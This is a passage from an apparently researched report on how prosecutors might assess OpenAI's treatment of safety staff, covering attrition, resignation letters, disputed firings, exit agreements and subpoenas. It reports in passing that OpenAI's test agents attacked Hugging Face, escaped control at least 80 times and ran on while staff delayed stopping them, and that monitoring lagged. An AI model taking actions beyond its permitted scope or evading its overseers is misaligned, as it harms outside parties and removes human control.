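Recent evidence supported the part about holding back models. Constantin adds that in the week of the essay, OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. That doesn't contradict Robinson's argument that a company which depends on catching each problem will eventually miss one.

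华尔街见闻 notes that Robinson advertised for a safety transparency editor on September 10, less than a month before the essay appeared, so his team had permission to hire at that point. It may still have been short of staff, or he may have made up his mind only after the September escape.

### Nearly half of a team

The best-known figure for attrition at an AI company comes from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained by August 2024. About 14 people, or 47%, had therefore left.

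Ordinary turnover might be 15% a year, which would mean four or five departures a year from a group of 30. Kokotajlo said the exodus took place during 2024, so the period was probably closer to eight months than to a year, and about three departures would be expected.

The 15% is a reasonable assumption. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 what share of AI companies' hires were still there two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic (an annual loss of about 11%), 78% at Google DeepMind (about 12%), 67% at OpenAI (about 18%) and 64% at Meta (about 20%). These figures cover all kinds of staff, so they give a prosecutor a rough baseline for each company but no information about its safety team.

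Chance alone seems very unlikely to explain 14 departures. If each of the 30 people had a 15% chance of leaving in a year and decided independently, the probability of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 26,000.

But colleagues don't decide independently. Suppose the 30 people formed five groups of six, and each group either stayed or left together, again with a 15% chance of leaving. The expected loss is still four or five people, but the odds of losing at least 14 are now about 1 in 38, because only three groups have to leave. In an industry with a few dozen safety teams, one team would lose that many people in a year by chance, and the press would write about that team.

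Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". But people can leave for the same reason without coordinating. The staff in his count had all been at the company during Altman's removal and return in November 2023, and many had worked for Leike and Sutskever. A team that loses both leaders and then closes will probably lose more people whether or not its budget was fair.

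The count is also one person's estimate. Kokotajlo left in April but counted departures up to August, presumably with help from friends still at OpenAI. Goldman names ten other people who had left. It isn't clear whether the 14 include Kokotajlo or two researchers whom OpenAI fired that spring. "Working on AGI safety" is also a loose category. If the group actually had 40 members, 14 departures would be 35%.

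Kokotajlo's figures leave out new hires, so they show roughly what share of the group left but not how much it shrank. If OpenAI had hired ten people for the same work, the group would have shrunk from 30 to 26, about 13%, despite losing nearly half its original members and a lot of experience. Kokotajlo also said that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

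OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record on safety and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but it did not offer a different number. A prosecutor could get the exact figures from personnel records, including figures for comparable researchers who did not work on safety. If those researchers left at the same rate, the 47% would be evidence of general turnover among OpenAI's researchers in 2024, not of how the company treated safety staff.

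### Other reasons people leave

Rivals pay very well for people who understand frontier models. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Few safety researchers have probably received such offers, but many have the same skills as the people who did. Departing employees also have reason to mention their principles and leave out the salary.

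Several of the people who left OpenAI's safety teams went to Anthropic, including Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu, a former member of Superalignment. Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that this was a familiar pattern by July 2026. A researcher who leaves one alignment job for a similar one elsewhere has probably not lost interest in the work or become afraid of the technology, so such a move is somewhat better evidence of dissatisfaction with the old employer than a move into a different field.

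Safety staff moving from OpenAI to Anthropic is still weak evidence, because engineers of every kind were moving the same way. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Some safety staff also went the other way, such as Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic to run OpenAI's Preparedness team. Wu eventually left Anthropic too. According to Huxiu, he told *New York Magazine* that both companies had found reasons to keep building, with OpenAI stressing AI's benefits and Anthropic stressing how irresponsible its rivals were.

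Wealth is another explanation for the departures. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Early employees of either company may never need to work again. After Robinson's essay appeared, some people online proposed requiring anyone who leaves OpenAI or a rival for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold.

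It seems fair to ask whether money influenced a resignation, but the answer would be hard to interpret. Having money makes it easier to leave even when it isn't the reason for leaving, and someone who has been unhappy for years may speak up only once they can afford to. An employee who resigns before their shares vest, meaning before they fully own them, may also give up a large sum. Prosecutors could compare resignation dates with the vesting schedule. Several departures in the week after a large block of shares vested would point to money as a motive. People who gave up unvested shares would be more believable if they cited other reasons.

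Some people also leave because they think AI safety work matters more elsewhere. Brundage founded AVERI to audit AI companies from outside, and said that you don't want companies to grade their own homework. His argument applies to the whole industry, and he could have held it even while working for a very well-run safety team.

### Those who stay

Anyone who judges OpenAI from public statements will hear mostly from its harshest critics, because people who leave in protest write essays and journalists call them. The 16 or so people who remained on the company's AGI safety work in August 2024 published no joint account of why they stayed. Some may have thought Leike was wrong about priorities. Others may have agreed with him but stayed because they believed they could do more good inside the company or were waiting for their shares to vest.

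In 2026 more of the employees who stayed began to speak out. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. By September more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the July letter on slowing AI development.

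Hubinger and Coxon seem to hold similar views of the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Whether someone resigns therefore depends partly on what they think they can achieve by staying, so prosecutors can't measure how worried a safety team is by counting resignations. Hubinger could tell prosecutors what is happening inside the company now, but he depends on it for his salary. Coxon is free to talk, though his knowledge will soon be out of date.

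Both groups have reason to slant their accounts. People who quit on principle want to believe it was worth it, and people who stayed want to believe the company is doing reasonably well. Prosecutors would do best to interview people from both groups about the same events, starting with those who left quietly, because they are the least committed to any public version.

### A resignation letter as notice

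A resignation letter can be useful evidence even when turnover was normal, because it can show what lawyers call notice, meaning that a manager had received a warning about a specific danger before going ahead.

Suppose that three days before a model's release, an evaluator writes to the head of product that the team has not run the biological-weapons tests, although the draft safety report lists them as done. The evaluator then resigns. If the company publishes the report unchanged, the head of product will find it very hard to claim ignorance, even if the evaluator was the only person to quit that year or left for a better salary.

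Most of the famous resignation statements contain nothing like this. When Coxon wrote that companies were gambling with people's lives, he did not identify a product, a missing test or a person whom a release might harm. Executives at these companies have publicly said much the same. Proof that they knew AI was dangerous in general would do little to show that they knew a particular statement to a customer was false.

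A warning offered to prove notice can also avoid the rule against hearsay. Federal judges normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. But a prosecutor can offer the evaluator's letter to show that the head of product read it. The judge can then admit the letter even if the evaluator never testifies, but may tell jurors not to treat it as proof that the tests were missing. Prosecutors would need the test logs or a witness to prove that they were.

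Prosecutors can use an employee's statement against the company, as proof that the statement is true, if it concerns the employee's work and the employee made it while still in the job. Leike posted his criticisms the day after his last day, and Robinson's essay appeared after he had resigned. Their internal emails from the previous month would therefore be much easier to use than their public statements.

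A warning also shows knowledge only from the day it arrives, so Robinson's essay can't prove what OpenAI's executives knew in June 2026, when on-call staff let the agents' run continue. It could matter for later events, though. If another model escaped in 2027 and staff again took more than two hours to stop it, OpenAI could hardly call the delay unforeseeable, since a former member of its safety team had described the problem in a national magazine.

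The essay adds less on the general danger, because OpenAI's own directors knew about it. Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, who had joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September. According to 华尔街见闻, Christiano had written that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

Public farewells may help prosecutors most by pointing to earlier private warnings. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time, which implies meetings and probably messages. Brundage wrote that he had already told executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. A prosecutor could subpoena those communications to find out whether any of the gaps involved the conduct under investigation.

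Letters can also help the company. Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", which a defence lawyer would quote against any claim that staff deliberately deceived the public. The company's response to a letter can help too. If managers looked into the missing tests, delayed the release by a week and wrote back to the evaluator with the results, they would have the kind of example that prosecutors ask for under the ECCP.

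## Dismissals, secrecy agreements and internal reporting

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny this and say the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

A prosecutor can learn more from a dismissal than from a resignation, because managers decide to fire someone, on a known date and usually with a reason on file. If the real reason was the employee's warning, the firing is evidence of how management treats warnings, and it discourages further ones. Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits in Stubben and Welch's study, and a company that frightens its staff out of reporting loses whatever benefit those reports bring.

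### What prosecutors ask about retaliation

The Sentencing Guidelines require an effective compliance program to let employees report possible crimes without fear of retaliation. The ECCP also covers reports of breaches of company policy and the code of conduct, according to wording from the 2019 version quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Updated DOJ Guidance Should Spark Whistleblower Compliance Check Up*. It would therefore cover an evaluator's report that the company skipped a test required by its own safety framework, even if no law required the test.

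Prosecutors ask whether a company has an anonymous reporting channel "and, if not, why not", and whether employees know about the channel and use it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, objects in its blog post *Honest Corporate Disclosure Dims Under New DOJ Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* that the Justice Department encourages anonymity without requiring it.

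In 2024 the Department added questions about retaliation. Prosecutors now ask whether the company has a policy against it and trains staff on whistleblower law. They also compare how the company disciplines people who reported misconduct with how it disciplines others who took part in it. NAVEX (2024), which sells compliance software, quotes Justice Department official Nicole Argentieri saying that prosecutors would look at the "treatment of employees who report misconduct" as well as policies and training. The National Law Review warns that an anti-retaliation policy can give employees a false sense of security, because companies have fired people who reported through internal channels.

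The U.S. Department of Justice also has prosecutors ask whether a company told disciplined employees the actual reasons for the discipline. If it didn't, they ask whether it had a legal reason for withholding them or gave a pretext to protect itself from whistleblowing or outside scrutiny.

A 2002 federal law makes some retaliation a crime. Anyone who intentionally harms a person's livelihood because that person gave a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence faces up to ten years in prison. The law doesn't cover retaliation for reports to a manager, a journalist or a private testing group.

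### The three dismissals of October 2026

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports these details and what each of them says about the firing.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute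 over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9 it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but has not publicly said what the information was or who received it.

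*The Wall Street Journal* reported more details on October 22. According to Free Press Journal's summary of that report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the investigation began after a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article said Astra's design improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff found that some of the three had been exchanging disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved for such use but said using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

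Some of these facts support OpenAI. The trigger was apparently a news article about an unreleased product, which almost any company would investigate. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous, because weeks earlier police had arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Under the ECCP, prosecutors expect companies to control how staff use personal phones and disappearing messages for work, because deleted messages can't be produced as evidence. A company that ignored such use could lose credit with prosecutors.

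But OpenAI already knew Greenblatt. Redwood had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, and EconoTimes reports that METR and Redwood had also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from July 21 to August 11, so some contact with him was normal. The dispute is probably about whether the researchers' permission to discuss the agents' behavior also covered the design of a new model. OpenAI should be able to show prosecutors the written terms of that permission, if there were any.

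The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company or being the source of the Astra article. Their letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Some messages disappeared, so both sides may be unable to prove what those messages contained.

The three gave different explanations for their dismissals. This is weak evidence either way, because the explanations could differ whether a single investigation had found separate violations or the company had looked for any excuse to remove three inconvenient people.

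The fired safety researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or narrow outside auditors' access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, which it named as an embedded assessor in November. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings affected the agreed scope of that work.

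Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. OpenAI would have trouble making that promise without exceptions, because a description of a model's weaknesses that helps an auditor may also help a thief.

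### Earlier disputed dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material.

Aschenbrenner also says the dispute that led to his firing began earlier. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and after a security incident he sent it to some directors. By his account, the company gave him a formal warning for this, and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him over the other document instead of warning him again. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure.

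A record confirming Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation would be very strong evidence, because the Sentencing Guidelines reward companies whose compliance staff can speak directly to the board. Without one, prosecutors have only his recollection and the company's denial. OpenAI could also say that he bypassed the people responsible for security, since he was a researcher, not a compliance officer.

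OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. She had warned that OpenAI couldn't reliably keep such content from teenagers and that its controls on child-exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

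Her case depends on different evidence from the others. Investigators could interview the colleague who complained and find out whether the complaint came before or after her objections to adult mode. Even a genuine complaint wouldn't settle why she was dismissed if OpenAI usually responded to similar complaints with a warning.

Google has had a similar dispute, though not over a frontier-model safety team. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led its ethical AI group, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been gathering evidence about Google's treatment of her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, who had left two months earlier. Gebru says Google fired her after a dispute over a research paper, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta in September 2025, saying it had fired him for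 reporting security failures. Meta said he had performed poorly. No disputed dismissal of AI safety staff at Anthropic or xAI appears to be public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also discouraged criticism from people who had already left. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that month that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned.

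An employee of a private company that pays largely in shares could lose most of their savings by refusing to sign. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares at stake made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. In some cases OpenAI gave people seven days to decide.

The day after the first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Days later *Vox* published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel shares. His signature proves that he approved the documents but not that he read them closely, so prosecutors would look for an email or a meeting in which someone had explained the provision to him.

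On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Some pressure may have remained, because employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only at sales the company arranges. Shutting critics out of those sales could hurt them almost as much as taking their shares. When five senators asked OpenAI that July to rule out doing so, it answered only that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity.

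*The Washington Post* reported the same month that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up government rewards for successful tips and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

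An SEC rule prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing employees to waive whistleblower rewards. The SEC didn't need to show that the waiver had stopped anyone from reporting. The agency does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

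Prosecutors can still learn what employees who left quietly before May 2024 saw, because no private contract can stop a former employee from answering a grand jury subpoena.

### Where staff can take a concern

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Employees can go to a manager, human resources, legal staff or an anonymous hotline, and the policy forbids retaliation.

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic gave staff an anonymous way to report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a route to the board for reports about that officer. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Anthropic had used such clauses in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 a cofounder said that anyone who had signed one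 was free to raise safety concerns.

Google and Meta have company-wide codes of conduct that cover their AI staff, forbid retaliation and offer anonymous reporting. But companies write such codes mainly to address bribery and harassment, and an evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may not see a hotline as the place to say so. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its employees had whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", but it gave little detail, and few of the problems evaluators find are imminent.

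California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An executive would find it hard to deny having heard of a concern that appeared in two quarterly reports. If the channel received no reports, though, staff may have had no concerns or may have given up raising them, as staff did at HSBC.

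### Which concerns the law protects

Employers in most of the United States can fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, so a researcher who says a lawful product is reckless may have no protection. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

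SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

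Beiermeister's objections to adult mode would probably fall short of that. Her warning about child-exploitation material might qualify under California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking the law. A complaint that Astra's reasoning was hard to read would also have to be linked to a catastrophe or to a promise in OpenAI's published framework.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients. These include the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem, but not METR or Redwood Research. So if OpenAI fired Korbak only for what he told METR, SB 53 would probably not protect him, even if everything he said was true and important. He would have a better case if OpenAI actually fired him for something he told managers.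 According to Free Press Journal, *The Wall Street Journal* described the three as having campaigned inside OpenAI for models whose reasoning people can follow.

In a lawsuit under SB 53, the employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for a legitimate reason. These rules are much harder on employers than those of a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

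Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor. This protection covers employees of Meta, Alphabet and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, and would extend to those of OpenAI and Anthropic once they sell shares to the public. Many Google DeepMind staff work in London, where British law protects a worker who reports a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI staff who report serious security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety.

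These limits do not bind prosecutors judging a compliance program. A company might lawfully fire an evaluator for complaining about a skipped test, and prosecutors could still treat the firing as a sign that staff were afraid to report problems. Conversely, the firing of an employee who raised a protected concern may not be such a sign if the employee also leaked trade secrets that week.

### Records that separate retaliation from discipline

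A prosecutor would start with the dates. If OpenAI opened its investigation because of the Astra article, the file should show that and list everyone who knew the design. It would look much worse for OpenAI if security staff had begun investigating the three researchers before the article appeared, soon after an argument with an executive. A firing soon after a complaint suggests retaliation, but people who work on safety complain often, so almost any firing would come soon after some complaint.

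How OpenAI treated similar cases is probably more informative. Suppose that 30 people knew about Astra's design, and that OpenAI checked all their phones and found that 12 had used disappearing messages with outsiders. If it fired only three of the 12, all safety researchers who had criticized the company, it would need to explain why the other nine kept their jobs. If only three had used such messages and it fired all of them, that would look like ordinary discipline. If it checked only three phones, the results wouldn't show whether it enforced the rule evenly. OpenAI had previously fired Aschenbrenner over outside sharing, but he was also a safety researcher and a critic. Prosecutors would need examples from product and research teams, including any executives who used Signal for work.

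The next issue is who made the decision. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. That manager may have been passing on a decision by security staff who knew nothing of Korbak's views on monitoring. But an impartial decision can rest on a biased report. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about a law protecting military reservists, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a hostile supervisor's accusations lead someone else to fire an employee. So prosecutors would trace the accusation to the person who first made it, and compare the written reason for the firing with what the company told the employee and the public.

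Prosecutors would also check how the company handled the employee's concern. The company would be in a fairly strong position if managers had investigated the concern, answered it in writing and later fired the employee over an unrelated leak. Without an investigation, the firing would be harder to defend, even if the employee had really broken the rules.

The House Democrats' letter, citing *The New York Times*, alleges that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers say OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter did not mention the warnings.

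OpenAI's account of the breach doesn't describe any such exchange. If emails confirm it, prosecutors would have evidence of a refused request, as they did at TD Bank. They would also want to know what happened to the two employees' jobs, pay and assignments afterwards.

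## What investigators have demanded and courts have heard

Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Of the known inquiries that bear on a frontier AI company's safety work, it is the only one that officials have called criminal. Most of the others are civil, so a company could lose money or have to change its practices but could not be convicted. A demand for records shows what a government lawyer wants to read and is not a finding of wrongdoing.

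| Date in 2026 | Who | Kind | Subject | Bearing on safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution | Criminal subpoena | University shooting | Organization charts, ChatGPT staff lists, policies on threats |
| June | Florida's attorney general | Civil lawsuit | Harms from ChatGPT | Alleges a broken compute pledge and rushed testing |
| June | Several states | Subpoena, apparently civil | Safety of ChatGPT users | Not public |
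| August | 15 attorneys general | Letter, apparently civil | Hugging Face breach | Asks OpenAI to keep records of oversight and staff concerns |
| August | Alabama's attorney general | Civil subpoena | Hugging Face breach | Names of staff who raised concerns, and the related documents |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley | Congressional | Hugging Face breach | Internal messages and leaders' reasons for decisions |
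| September | California's attorney general | Subpoena, apparently civil | Incidents involving OpenAI's models | Not public |
| By November | Delaware's Department of Justice | Subpoena, kind not stated | Hugging Face breach | Not public |
| November | California's attorney general | Civil lawsuit | Hugging Face breach and similar incidents | Alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety and broke its own policies |

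### Florida's criminal investigation

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the accused, Phoenix Ikner, and then began investigating OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases the legal theory on Florida law, under which someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

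Prosecutors asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also asked for charts of the company's executives, department heads and senior managers on March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024, and April 17, 2025, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT on each date.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, so Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike should appear on the March chart but not the October one. The AGI Readiness team closed later in October, between the dates of the last two charts. Florida has not said why it chose these dates, and it may not have had the teams in mind. The first date is the start of the period covered by its request for policies, the last is the day of the shooting, and October 1 is roughly halfway between them.

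The staff lists may be more useful than the charts. If they showed 40 people reviewing threats in both March 2024 and April 2025, while the number of users had tripled, that would resemble TD Bank's flat budget. Investigators probably couldn't learn much about Superalignment from the lists, because its researchers studied future systems and may not have counted as ChatGPT staff.

Florida did not ask for budgets, records of refused requests, or internal messages about the shooting. With only charts and lists, prosecutors could see that a manager had left, but not whether the manager had resigned, changed jobs or lost an argument. They would need another subpoena to find out what executives knew.

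OpenAI says it cooperated with law enforcement over this shooting and another in Florida, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). No charge against the company or decision to close the investigation appears to be public.

### Demands after the Hugging Face breach

On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including laws that protect consumers and personal data (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records and warned that a court could penalize it for losing them.

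OpenAI has had notice since August 3 to keep any records about oversight of model evaluations, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards, "including but not limited to additional human monitoring". House Democrats have alleged that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach, and the notice covers any written record of those warnings. The attorneys general also quoted a Reuters report that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. This complaint about staffing comes from anonymous sources.

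They also demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activities. About eight weeks later, the company fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the breach. The letter was not a court order, and OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. But the company knew that 15 states had warned it about retaliation, so its lawyers probably documented the reasons carefully.

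Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further later that month. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a civil law, and contains 16 requests. Six of them bear directly on safety staff and oversight:

- Request 1 is for the identity of every employee, officer and agent involved in the breach or in the testing that led to it.
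- Requests 5 and 6 are for a detailed description of the safety measures around that testing, and for the documents about them. The documents may be less tidy than the description.
- Request 8 is for the identity of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern "relating to the safety or security of any model testing".
- Request 9 is for all documents about those concerns.
- Request 14 is for policies and oversight meant to keep evaluations safe, including material about concerns that they were lacking.

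Request 8 has no start date and isn't limited to the breach, so it would cover any complaint an evaluator made in 2024 about the testing of GPT-4o. Request 9 would cover the manager's reply. Together they would give Alabama much of what federal prosecutors look for when they ask, under the ECCP, how a company responded to specific concerns.

Alabama did not ask for safety budgets, compute, reporting lines or turnover, but some of this information could still appear in the documents it did request. An email asking for two more people to watch test runs would probably count as a document about a concern, while a spreadsheet of a research team's quarterly compute probably wouldn't.

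If OpenAI has no documents that match a request, it must say so in writing, and the people who compile its response must supply an affidavit. If it answered that nobody had complained about testing, a former evaluator who had kept a copy of a complaint could show that the answer was false.

To comply with request 8, OpenAI has to draw up a list of its internal critics. Alabama can then interview them, but their managers may also see the list, and other employees may become more reluctant to complain. The state could have reduced these risks by asking for the complaints first and the names later. OpenAI's response to the subpoena does not appear to be public.

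### California, Delaware and the Senate

California served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, ignored or missed signs of trouble before the breach, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

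The allegation about internal policies is probably the most useful of these to a prosecutor, because it can be checked. For example, if a policy required a named person to approve restarting a test, a prosecutor can check whether that person did. An allegation about a company's culture is much harder to prove, and executives can answer it with examples of launches they delayed.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to its published reports on the breach and its stronger safeguards. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it wouldn't answer a claim that OpenAI broke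 its own rules.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware has also served an investigative subpoena. Delaware and California both obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in October 2025, so they have a reason other states lack to ask about oversight. The earlier subpoena from several states, reportedly led by New York, concerned the safety of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI told Condon that it would respond constructively.

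Senator Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman in early September to request internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions by October 1 (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its technical report and giving outside investigators too little information. OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

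Congress can't prosecute anyone, but a false answer to Hawley could be riskier for OpenAI than its 2024 reply to five senators about the compute pledge. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee sent the letters this time. That makes the federal law against false statements more likely to apply.

The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the breach. Federal grand juries work in secret, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that there is no investigation. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, according to the letter from the 15 attorneys general. The FBI may therefore have begun by looking for an unknown hacker.

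Far less is public about the other companies. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexual images made with xAI's Grok. It isn't public whether the state has asked about the three safety employees who left xAI around that time. Meta's August 2026 settlement with a coalition of attorneys general, worth $17 billion, provides for an independent auditor, but the case was about children's use of social media, not the testing of AI models. No government demand for records on safety staffing at Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to be public.

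### Departures and testing in civil lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, in a civil case separate from the criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's summary of the case says they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Much of the detail in the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is familiar, including the 20% compute pledge, the 1–2% that Superalignment reportedly received, and the closure of that team and AGI Readiness.

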